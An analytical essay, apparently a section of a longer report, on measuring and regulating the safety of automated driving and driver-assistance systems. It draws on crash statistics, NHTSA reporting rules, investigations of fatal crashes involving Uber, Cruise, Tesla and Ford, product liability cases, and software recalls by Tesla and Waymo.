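Tesla's safety report for the third quarter of 2025 gave one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot technology in use, one per 993,000 miles for Teslas driven without it, and one per 702,000 miles for American drivers in general. Taken at face value, these figures make a Tesla on Autopilot nine times as safe as the average car.

Much of the difference could come from the choice of road. Suppose drivers crash once per 3 million miles on freeways and once per 750,000 miles on other roads, and driver assistance has no effect on safety. If 95% of the miles with assistance are on freeways but only 40% of the miles without it are, driving with assistance will appear more than twice as safe, with one crash per 2.6 million miles compared with one per 1.1 million without it.

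Tesla also counts only crashes in which an airbag or similar restraint goes off, while national statistics include many milder ones. In Waymo's cities, human drivers have about four police-reported crashes per million miles, but only about one that sets off an airbag in their own car. The average American car is also older than the average Tesla and often lacks its safety equipment, which makes the comparison with the average driver especially favorable to Tesla. Adjusting for such differences can reverse the result, as it did in Goodall's estimate for one automation feature.

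No adjustment of this kind can remove the effect of the human driver, who corrects many of the software's mistakes before they become crashes. Tesla's figures might therefore show that the software is safe with a driver supervising it, but not that it is safe alone.

Tesla has run robotaxis in Austin since June 2025, at first with an employee on board who could intervene. It must report their crashes, but no rule requires it to report their mileage. A crash count is hard to judge without mileage, since ten crashes would be a bad record over 100,000 miles but could be a good one over 10 million. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) states that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, which makes it impossible to know how often other companies' cars crash.

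### What companies must report

Most of these crash counts come from NHTSA's Standing General Order, which since 2021 has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving and Level 2 driver assistance. It covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so the software may not have been driving at impact even if the federal record lists it as "engaged". NHTSA created the order mainly to find defects, and the reports are better suited to that than to measuring crash rates.

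Until June 2025, operators of automated driving systems had to report even trivial damage. Infobae counts 797 crashes that Waymo reported in six months. But in about 40% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

The third amendment to NHTSA's crash-reporting order, in force since 16 June 2025, requires operators to report a crash without injuries if the damage exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, they must report only crashes in which the automated car was the sole vehicle or struck something. Waymo (2025) argues that this makes it impossible to compare minor crashes with those of human drivers, because no human records follow the same rule. Waymo can still compare injuries and airbag deployments, but a fall in total reports after June 2025 wouldn't show that the cars had improved.

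The amendment also removed the question about whether the police were investigating. Without that question, outsiders might not be able to tell that the police were involved. In 46% of the crashes for which the older forms named a police agency, the written account didn't mention the police, and Jang's AI model classified the crash as too minor to report to them.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the written account, the software version, and whether the car was within its operational design domain. Nearly all the accounts that Teoh and colleagues read had something blacked out, and some had no text left.

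In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (November 2026) reported three more U.S. deaths in crashes where Tesla had told NHTSA that one of its systems was engaged, and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted records. If the software version is missing, a reader may not know whether the car was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, or whether Tesla has since replaced that version. Without the written account of the crash, the reader may be unable to tell whether the car failed to brake for something ahead or another driver ran a red light. Investigators can get more information, but usually for only a few crashes.

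IIHS wants NHTSA to bar operators from completely redacting their written accounts of crashes and to require every operator to report its mileage by month and place. Outsiders could then calculate each company's crash rate. IIHS president David Harkey said the current system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

### What a good average can hide

Fleet records are the best evidence of average safety because they include real pedestrians and weather, and mistakes nobody thought to simulate. But they can't justify the launch that produced them, because they are collected after it. Waymo uses tests and a safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough, and later checks that decision against the crash record.

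The record also combines results from many versions of the software. If an update had doubled the rate of injury crashes over Waymo's latest 50 million miles, the reduction over all 271 million miles would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. Those 50 million miles alone would show about 67 injury crashes instead of 34, far too many to be due to chance. Waymo combines versions because small groups give less certain results, which is reasonable for estimating the overall effect. Publishing results by quarter and by software version would be much more useful for detecting a bad update.

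Even a separate count for each version can miss dangerous behavior that rarely causes a crash. Waymo's cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses, and a car can do this many times without hitting a child or adding to the crash statistics. According to Infobae, Koopman warns that combined safety figures can be used as publicity that plays down unusual failures. A regulator therefore needs records of traffic violations and near misses as well as injuries.

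A fleet's good average may also be weak evidence of its safety for a particular group. In the IIHS study, Waymo was involved in three reportable crashes with cyclists. The best estimate put its rate of such crashes 19% above that of human drivers, but the true rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's later and larger record is much more reassuring for cyclists, but by then the robotaxis had driven more than 200 million further miles among them.

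### Starting small

A company can avoid part of this problem by releasing a few cars in a small area and adding more only if the results are good. Waymo expanded in roughly this way, from 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 to 20.9 million there in 2024. After 7.1 million miles, its researchers reported 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Those miles are less than 3% of its present total, so most people who have shared a street with a Waymo did so after that evidence existed.

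The available figures support this approach. Waymo's cars each drive very roughly 50,000 miles a year, so a new company with 100 cars driving as much would cover about 5 million. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have about 19 injury crashes over that distance, while a system as good as Waymo's would have three or four. A year of crash data would therefore be enough to tell the two apart clearly. If the new cars were five times as dangerous as human drivers, they would have about eight injury crashes a month and about a 5% chance of a fatal crash in the first month, and the company could stop them within weeks. Such a trial would still put people at risk, but far fewer than a full launch would.

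Evidence from one stage of a release supports the next only as far as the conditions match, and Waymo's record so far includes no appreciable snow. A failure that happens once in 50 million miles will probably not appear while the fleet is small. Staged release protects people only if someone reviews the results before the fleet grows, and American federal law doesn't require a company to wait for that review.

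For driver assistance, the stages may also be too short. Tesla planned to take version 15 of its software from a first group of customers to wide release within weeks. A large first group could drive millions of miles in that time, enough to reveal a sharp rise in injury crashes. But in the IIHS studies, drivers were still becoming less attentive after a month with a new system, so driver and software together could look safer in the first few weeks than they will be later.

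## What investigations of fatal and serious crashes found

Crash statistics show how often a fleet crashes but seldom why. Investigators with a car's recorded data can follow a single crash in steps of a tenth of a second and find a weakness that doesn't show up in averages. Their reports can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because investigators pick crashes that killed someone or alarmed the public, and nobody investigates the trips on which the same software braked in time.

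The reports can help show whether engineers could have found the cause by studying the design before launch. Hindsight makes the cause look easier to find than it was, so a fairer test is whether the company already knew about the hazard or had good reason to look for it.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's experimental automated driving system was driving the car, a Volvo XC90, while one employee supervised from behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents but can't make rules, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact,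 but the software never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the left lane, or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
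| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane |

Each time the software reclassified the woman walking across the road, it discarded the record of where she had been. It therefore kept treating her as a new object, which it predicted would either stay still or travel along a lane.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, only emergency braking could have prevented the collision. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second in such situations, in case of a false alarm, and relied on the supervisor to act in the meantime. The car didn't alert her when the wait began. After that second, it would brake as hard as Uber allowed only if that would avoid the collision completely. It was too late to avoid it completely, so the car sounded an alert, began to slow gradually and hit the woman at 39 mph.

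Uber's test car had time to stop without emergency braking. It was 74 metres away when the pedestrian entered the lane next to its own, and it needed only about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph within Uber's limits on braking. If the software had correctly predicted her path two and a half seconds before impact, the car could probably have avoided her.

The supervisor was streaming a video on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. It had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. When a British test centre recreated the crash with a dummy, a standard Volvo XC90 either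 avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber knew that people might cross the road outside a crosswalk. It trained its supervisors to expect this, and some had encountered such pedestrians while driving. Yet the software didn't allow for a pedestrian who intended to cross outside a crosswalk, and Uber hadn't corrected this weakness even after its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. According to Fortune (2019), the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan.

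After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's history when its classification changed, and phased out the one-second wait. Uber told investigators that the revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. Neither change needed better sensors, so competent design reviewers could have called for both before the car went on the road.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

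On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it began pulling over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

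The fullest accounts come from two reviews that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and that its report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two timelines and advised readers to assume that both reviews present Cruise as favourably as possible. If they do, their admissions of technical failure are more convincing.

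Cruise had designed the car to pull over after some collisions to reach a minimal risk condition. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car decided to move after its software misidentified the woman's location, the car's own location and the part of the car that had hit her. The car stopped early only because it detected a slipping wheel, without identifying the trapped woman as the cause. It might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

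The robotaxi had also driven badly before the impact. While the woman was crossing its lane, it more than doubled its speed because it predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. It then predicted paths for her and the other car that would collide, but it wasn't designed to account for them hitting each other. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she came back into its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, though few human drivers could react that fast.

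Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". A design team would probably never have listed this exact sequence of events, but it could have asked when moving after a collision would be dangerous. An obvious answer is when a person is under the car, however they got there.

A car that can't rule out that someone is trapped underneath it should stay where it is until a human has looked. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for remote staff, even if they block traffic. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxi strandings may have encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly.

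Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so this was the kind of hazard without a fault that ISO 21448 covers.

Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA described a robotaxi hitting a pedestrian after another driver's car had thrown her in front of it, but left out that the robotaxi then dragged her. Anyone relying on those reports would have missed the most serious design failure.

### Tesla in Key Largo, 2019

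On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami found in August 2025 that Tesla was 33% at fault and the driver 67%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). The trial judge later refused to overturn the verdict, the Greek newspaper Ta Nea reported in *Kαμπάνα σε Tesla* (2026).

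Tesla has appealed the $243 million verdict to the Eleventh Circuit. According to *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026), the victims' side told the court in September 2026 that Autopilot had defects and that Tesla had misled the driver about its safety. In November, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported Tesla's reply that the driver's recklessness caused the crash. Tesla has argued that the driver's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed.

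Designers can't stop drivers from dropping their phones, but they can expect drivers to look away from the road. Tesla had been warned about this before the 2019 crash that killed Benavides Leon. After a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB asked six manufacturers, including Tesla, for better ways to detect whether drivers were paying attention. Tesla could have asked in a 2018 design review what Autopilot would do at a stop sign if the driver was looking at the floor. That might not have saved Benavides Leon if the accelerator was overriding the system, and the verdict doesn't settle this because juries don't explain their reasoning as investigators do.

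In June 2026, a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that the NTSB found the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator to full speed. The software therefore appears not to have been at fault.

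### Tesla in Arizona, 2023

In November 2023, 71-year-old Johna Story got out of her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun glare. A Tesla Model Y using Full Self-Driving hit and killed her at high speed. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) calls this the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation.

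Low sun is common, and anyone listing what might blind a camera would include it. The car could respond by slowing until it can stop within the distance it can see. If it can see 40 metres ahead, responds in half a second and brakes at 8 m/s², it has to stay below about 48 mph.

This works only if the system can determine how far its cameras can see. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed for its investigation of low visibility, Tesla's system didn't detect that common conditions had impaired its cameras until just before impact. Engineers could have tested for this failure on a closed track at sunset. It's less clear what Tesla knew in 2023, because the company settled with Story's daughter in 2026 on undisclosed terms and no court heard the evidence.

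### Ford's hands-free system, 2024

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives the clearest example of a known limit. In February and March 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia at more than 70 mph. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked, and three people in the stationary vehicles died.

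Ford had designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph, because a false alarm could make it brake for a sign or a bridge. The owner's manual didn't mention this limit. Drivers could still use the system hands-free at up to 80 mph. Automatic emergency braking was a separate system, but Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect current systems to react to a stationary vehicle in conditions like these, at high speed and at night. Between 65 and 80 mph, stopping for a stationary vehicle in the dark therefore depended almost entirely on the driver.

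Ford's safeguard was a camera that triggered a warning after the driver had looked away for five seconds, but a brief glance at the road restarted the count. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and mostly looked at the car's central screen for the rest. The European safety programme Euro NCAP counts repeated glances away from the road as distraction once they add up to 10 seconds out of 30, and resets the count only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds. A rule like this would have identified him as distracted, though he had already received two warnings in the half minute before the crash.

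In Philadelphia, the driver had been drinking and was probably using her phone. Investigators found that if a driver held a phone at the top of the steering wheel, the camera recorded them as looking at the road. BlueCruise also let her drive at 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit.

The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes, but it also criticised Ford's design. Ford replied that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (quoted in Skores, 2026, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). That may be true, but the cruise control ignored the stationary vehicles because Ford had designed it to. A reviewer with the specification could have asked before launch why Ford allowed hands-free driving at speeds where the system ignored stationary vehicles.

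### Product liability as proof after the fact

Under product liability law, a manufacturer may have to defend its design after someone has been hurt. The injured person must usually show that a defect in the product caused the harm. For a design defect, many American courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to warn people. Courts can order it to hand over internal documents, so a jury may see a safety analysis that no regulator asked for before launch. The jury won't see the NTSB's report, because federal law bars these reports from lawsuits for damages.

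Liability has advantages over approval in advance. No official has to write a test that anticipates every failure, and the company, which knows its product best, can choose how to make it safer.

How strongly liability deters a company depends on how much the company expects to pay in damages. Suppose a fix costs $200 million and would prevent 20 deaths, and the company pays $20 million for each death when the family sues and wins. If every family won, the company would pay $400 million, so it would save money by making the fix. If only a quarter won, it would pay $100 million and save money by leaving the fault alone.

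Families may lack the evidence to win because federal rules don't require cars to record what a driver assistance system was doing. Juries may also put most of the blame on the driver, as in Key Largo, though punitive damages can make up for some of this. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the appeals court to throw out the Key Largo verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. The limit would cut Tesla's total bill from $243 million to about $172 million.

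Business groups think liability already goes too far. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies argue that the $243 million crash verdict against Tesla could stifle innovative products (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). A manufacturers' association adds that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). I find the second objection weak where the product makes inattention more likely.

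The concern about innovation is more serious. If a driving system prevents ten deaths and causes one, the company may have to pay for the death it caused but receives nothing from the ten people it saved. The company might then hold back a system that would make the roads safer. Requiring proof before launch can also delay such a system.

Liability is also slow. More than seven years after the Key Largo crash, the appeal is still undecided, while California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after its robotaxi dragged the pedestrian. A new company with few assets may be unable to pay a large award, so the threat of one influences it less.

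Fear of lawsuits can discourage careful analysis. If an engineer predicts in a memo that drivers will look at their phones, a lawyer may later use the memo to show that the company knew of the risk. A company that fears this may prefer that nobody write the memo, unless the law requires a list of hazards before launch.

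## How NHTSA handles over-the-air updates

NHTSA can order a manufacturer to fix every car that has a safety defect, including cars that have never crashed. It doesn't have to wait for a court to decide who was to blame for a crash. Courts defined much of this power in the 1970s, in cases about broken wheels and burning carburettors. NHTSA now applies it to driving software, which a manufacturer can replace overnight with an over-the-air update.

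### From defect to remedy

Manufacturers must recall vehicles that breach a federal standard. They must also recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable risk to safety, even if no standard covers the faulty part. Driving software usually comes under the rule on defects. A recall has five steps:

1. The manufacturer decides that its vehicles have a safety defect or breach a standard.
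2. It files a report with NHTSA within five working days of the day it knew of the problem, or should have known.
3. It writes to the owners, normally within 60 days of the report.
4. It fixes the vehicles free of charge.
5. It tells NHTSA how many vehicles it has fixed, every quarter for two years and then once a year for three.

These duties apply to any such defect, however the manufacturer repairs it. NHTSA (2021) told Tesla that any company sending an over-the-air update to mitigate a defect that poses an unreasonable risk must also file a recall notice. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has called the word "recall" anachronistic for a wireless update, and it does wrongly suggest that owners must take their cars to a workshop. But filing the notice puts the defect on the public record, and the company must then account for every affected car.

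Companies often describe their recalls as "voluntary", which means only that they acted before NHTSA ordered them to. Once a company decides that a safety defect exists, the remaining steps are compulsory.

None of the steps requires NHTSA to approve an update before the company sends it. The agency told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve new technologies or vehicle systems in advance (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). This applies to updates that repair defects as well as those that add features, so the agency often learns about a repair after the cars are already using it.

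NHTSA has more control over vehicles that it has exempted from a standard. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) describes "operational authorizations" that limit what exempted automated vehicles may do. A company might start with slow trips in a small area and later ask for permission to do more. The notice contains no general requirement to submit each new software version.

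### How an investigation proceeds

NHTSA learns about possible defects from owners' complaints, companies' crash reports and news coverage. Its follow-up on the crash reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026. The public can also petition for an investigation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, about 1,000 cars by the agency's estimate, break the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three videos, and the agency lists no crashes. NHTSA has 120 days to grant or deny a petition, which puts the deadline for this one around 21 January 2027, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026).

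A formal investigation normally starts with a preliminary evaluation, in which NHTSA asks the manufacturer for records and judges whether the problem is serious enough to pursue. If it is, NHTSA upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, in which it may test vehicles and study crashes in detail. If it is still convinced there is a problem, it can send a recall request letter. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can announce an initial decision, hold a public meeting and order a recall, though few cases get that far. The manufacturer can fight the order in court.

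After a recall, the agency can open a recall query to find out whether the remedy works and whether the company included all the right vehicles. These queries are especially important for driving software, because a company can install an update in every car without fixing the fault.

### What counts as a defect in software

NHTSA (2016) said in an enforcement guidance bulletin on automated technology that it treats software, including updates delivered after the sale, as motor vehicle equipment. The manufacturer must recall software that creates an unreasonable safety risk, even if the software was never meant to affect safety.

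The bulletin gives two ways to establish a defect. If nobody knows the cause, the agency needs a significant number of failures, though this can be a small percentage of the vehicles. It also considers how often comparable parts fail and how badly a failure could hurt someone. If the agency knows the cause, it doesn't need any failures. For example, a programming error that will make a car fail to brake under certain conditions is a defect even if no car has met those conditions yet.

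This second rule works best for conventional code, where an engineer can point to the faulty line. Engineers may know that a neural network sometimes misses people carrying ladders, but not why. NHTSA would then have to wait for failures to happen and rely on the record of them.

The defect must also make future harm likely. The agency usually expects a "non-negligible" number of crashes or injuries, but a very small number is enough when the hazard is sufficiently serious. In the carburettor case, the court thought even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries from engine fires would be unreasonable.

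The bulletin also covers misuse. A system that lets drivers give up control may pose an unreasonable risk if it doesn't account for distracted drivers having to take over again. NHTSA published this in September 2016, more than seven years before Tesla recalled Autopilot for much the same reason. NHTSA also strongly encourages companies to find and fix safety problems before release and to discuss them with the agency, but the bulletin is guidance and doesn't have the force of law.

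### Tesla's recalls of driver assistance

In August 2021, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Teslas that had hit stationary emergency vehicles while Autopilot was on. In late September, without filing a recall, Tesla sent out an update that helped its cars detect flashing emergency lights in the dark, warn the driver and slow down.

On 12 October, the agency asked Tesla what had prompted the update and whether it planned to file a recall, and required it to give technical or legal reasons if it did not. NHTSA also asked whether the crashes under investigation would have ended differently with the new software. If the update would have prevented those crashes, Tesla would have had trouble arguing that the old software had no safety defects. Koopman told Transport Topics that the agency clearly wanted a recall. Tesla faced a fine of up to $22,992 a day for failing to answer, capped at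 about $115 million.

In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 362,000 cars with Full Self-Driving Beta, an earlier name for its supervised driving software. NHTSA had found that the software could roll through stop signs, go straight from a turn-only lane and respond too little to changes in the speed limit. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but filed the recall after NHTSA asked for one, and fixed the cars with an over-the-air update. The defect was in how the cars drove, not in a broken part, so NHTSA in effect enforced a minimum standard of driving that it had not written down.

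The emergency vehicle investigation meanwhile grew into an engineering analysis of how Autopilot kept drivers attentive. NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to have played a part. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 after discussions with the agency. The recall covered every Tesla model with any version of Autopilot, or 2,031,220 cars. Tesla's update added more prominent alerts and further checks on the driver.

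Four months later, NHTSA opened a recall query. Its *ODI Resume* (2024) lists 20 crashes and mentions concerns from the agency's preliminary tests of updated cars. One part of the remedy worked only if the owner switched it on, and the driver could easily switch it off. This is a poor safeguard against misuse, because the drivers who most need it are probably the least likely to choose it. Tesla had also sent other updates that seemed to address the same problems, and NHTSA wanted to know why Tesla had left them out of the recall.

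As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years later, the agency does not appear to have published a conclusion.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's school bus recall began with a routine software update, dated 20 August 2025, that changed how its robotaxis predicted what other road users would do. The robotaxis already had a feature that made them move out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a robotaxi waiting for a stopped school bus sometimes treated itself as an obstruction and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the update, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

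Engineers who tested only the new predictions might have missed the fault, because it arose from the combination of two features. They would have had to test the complete system beside a school bus, and school buses are common enough that a competent set of tests should include them.

Waymo sent the release to most of its fleet in mid-September, and the first incident it knows of happened on 22 September. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October after one report of a robotaxi passing a bus while children got off. The agency reasoned that there had probably been other incidents, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The Austin school district eventually documented 19 violations, including one while a student was crossing the street. Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had made a fix and would file a recall for that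 fix.

Waymo had finished updating all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. On 2 December its safety board considered the problem, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and still decided on a recall. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The violations continued after the update. NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026 and similar ones. In November, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on the grounds that "a majority of incidents" had happened after the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

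That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a citation requires police or a bus camera to catch the violation. A better measure would be how often robotaxis illegally pass the stopped school buses they encounter. By the zero-event formula, 3,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000. Waymo should be able to calculate the rate from the data its cars record.

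Waymo filed two more recalls in 2026 before it had a permanent fix. One, in May, covered robotaxis that could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. By 20 April, every affected vehicle had received an interim update that tightened the weather limits on the service and changed the maps (NHTSA, 2026). The agency asked Waymo to describe the final remedy once it had one.

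In June Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes cars driving past signs that marked a ramp as closed. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) counts at least 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in the San Francisco area. Waymo had taken its cars off freeways in May.

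In both cases the company shrank the operational design domain while its engineers worked on the software. This is an advantage of a centrally run fleet, because Waymo can stop all its cars from using freeways without asking anyone. A company that sells cars to the public could also switch off a feature remotely, but its customers would lose something they had paid for.

### Open investigations of Full Self-Driving

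NHTSA opened its investigation of Teslas in low visibility in October 2024, after four crashes that included the death in Arizona. The investigation covered about 2.4 million cars. Tesla then updated the software meant to detect when fog, glare or dust has impaired the cameras, but NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026 and extended it to more than 3.2 million cars. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports evidence that the system could still fail to warn drivers in time, and that in some crashes it lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

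In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate preliminary evaluation of traffic violations such as running red lights and turning into the wrong lane. It initially covered 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on red and hit another vehicle. Tesla updated its software in the week the investigation opened. Coverage from October 2026 still mentions the investigation, but not that it was upgraded or led to a recall.

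Both cases were apparently still open when Tesla began sending out version 15 in November 2026. Investigators can examine a suspect brake hose for years, but Tesla replaces its driving software while they are studying it. NHTSA must then work out whether a fault found in the old version remains in the new one, and a good record for the new version takes time to build.

### The update that broke a rear camera

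In May 2026, Tesla issued a recall because the rear camera screen on some cars running software version 2026.8.6 could stay blank for up to 11 seconds if the driver shifted into reverse just after the car came out of sleep mode. The federal standard for rear visibility requires the picture to appear within two seconds of the car starting to back up.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V283* (2026) covers 218,868 cars, all with an older computer that Tesla had stopped installing by January 2024. Tesla had certified these cars when it built them, and some had met the federal safety standard for years before the update made them noncompliant. Federal law forbids manufacturers from knowingly disabling equipment that a standard requires, but Tesla apparently didn't know about the fault when it sent the software.

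Tesla's engineers learned of the fault on 10 April, when the picture appeared late in one of the company's own test cars. They stopped the release that day and began sending a corrected version the next. Tesla then spent two weeks working out which customers' cars the fault could affect. On 27 April it decided that the cars breached the standard, and it filed its report on 4 May, the fifth working day after that. By then more than 99.92% of the cars had the new software, which left fewer than 180 without it. Tesla knew of 27 warranty claims and two field reports that might be related, but no crashes or injuries.

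The table compares these dates with those of Waymo's school bus recall.

| | Waymo, school buses | Tesla, rear camera |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers identify the fault | October 2025 | 10 April 2026 |
| Company starts sending the fix | 5 November | 11 April |
| Company decides on a recall | 2 December | 27 April |
| Company files its report | 10 December | 4 May |
| Time from first fix to report | 35 days | 23 days |

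Both companies started the repair weeks before they reported the defect. This order makes sense for the people in the cars, who get the fix without waiting for the paperwork. But it also means that NHTSA had no chance to question either fix before it reached the road. The reporting deadline depends on when the company knew or should have known about the defect, and a strict regulator could argue that a company already sending a repair knows enough to report it.

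Tesla didn't say when it began sending the faulty version, so outsiders can't work out how long drivers were exposed to it. NHTSA (2026) acknowledged the recall a day after Tesla filed it and expected owners' letters to go out on 3 July, nearly three months after most of the cars were fixed.

### Updates without a recall

A silent update repairs a safety defect without a recall notice. Owners may never learn that their car was dangerous, and researchers can't match the repair with earlier crashes. A car that has been off the network may also keep the old software without its owner knowing about the defect.

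It isn't always clear whether an update is a repair or an improvement. One that makes a car better at recognising emergency lights could be either. If every improvement to driving software counted as an admission of a defect, a company would have to file a recall for almost every release, or might delay improvements to avoid filing. The legal test is whether the old software posed an unreasonable risk, and the manufacturer makes that judgment first.

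NHTSA has closed some cases after updates appeared to fix the problem. In 2022, after about 300 complaints of Teslas braking for no apparent reason, it began investigating nearly 695,000 of the cars. Tesla had sent updates early that year. Complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026). The agency closed the case in July 2026, concluding that the updates had probably worked and that the braking had posed little risk.

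NHTSA similarly closed its investigation of a Tesla feature for moving a parked car by phone in April 2026. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports roughly 100 crashes among nearly 2.6 million cars, with minor damage and no injuries. Tesla had sent six updates, according to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* (2026). Coverage of these two closures mentions no recall.

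These decisions are consistent with the law, because a fault that poses no unreasonable risk doesn't require a recall. But they give companies a reason to send a fix quickly and say little about it, since the fault will look less serious once complaints fall.

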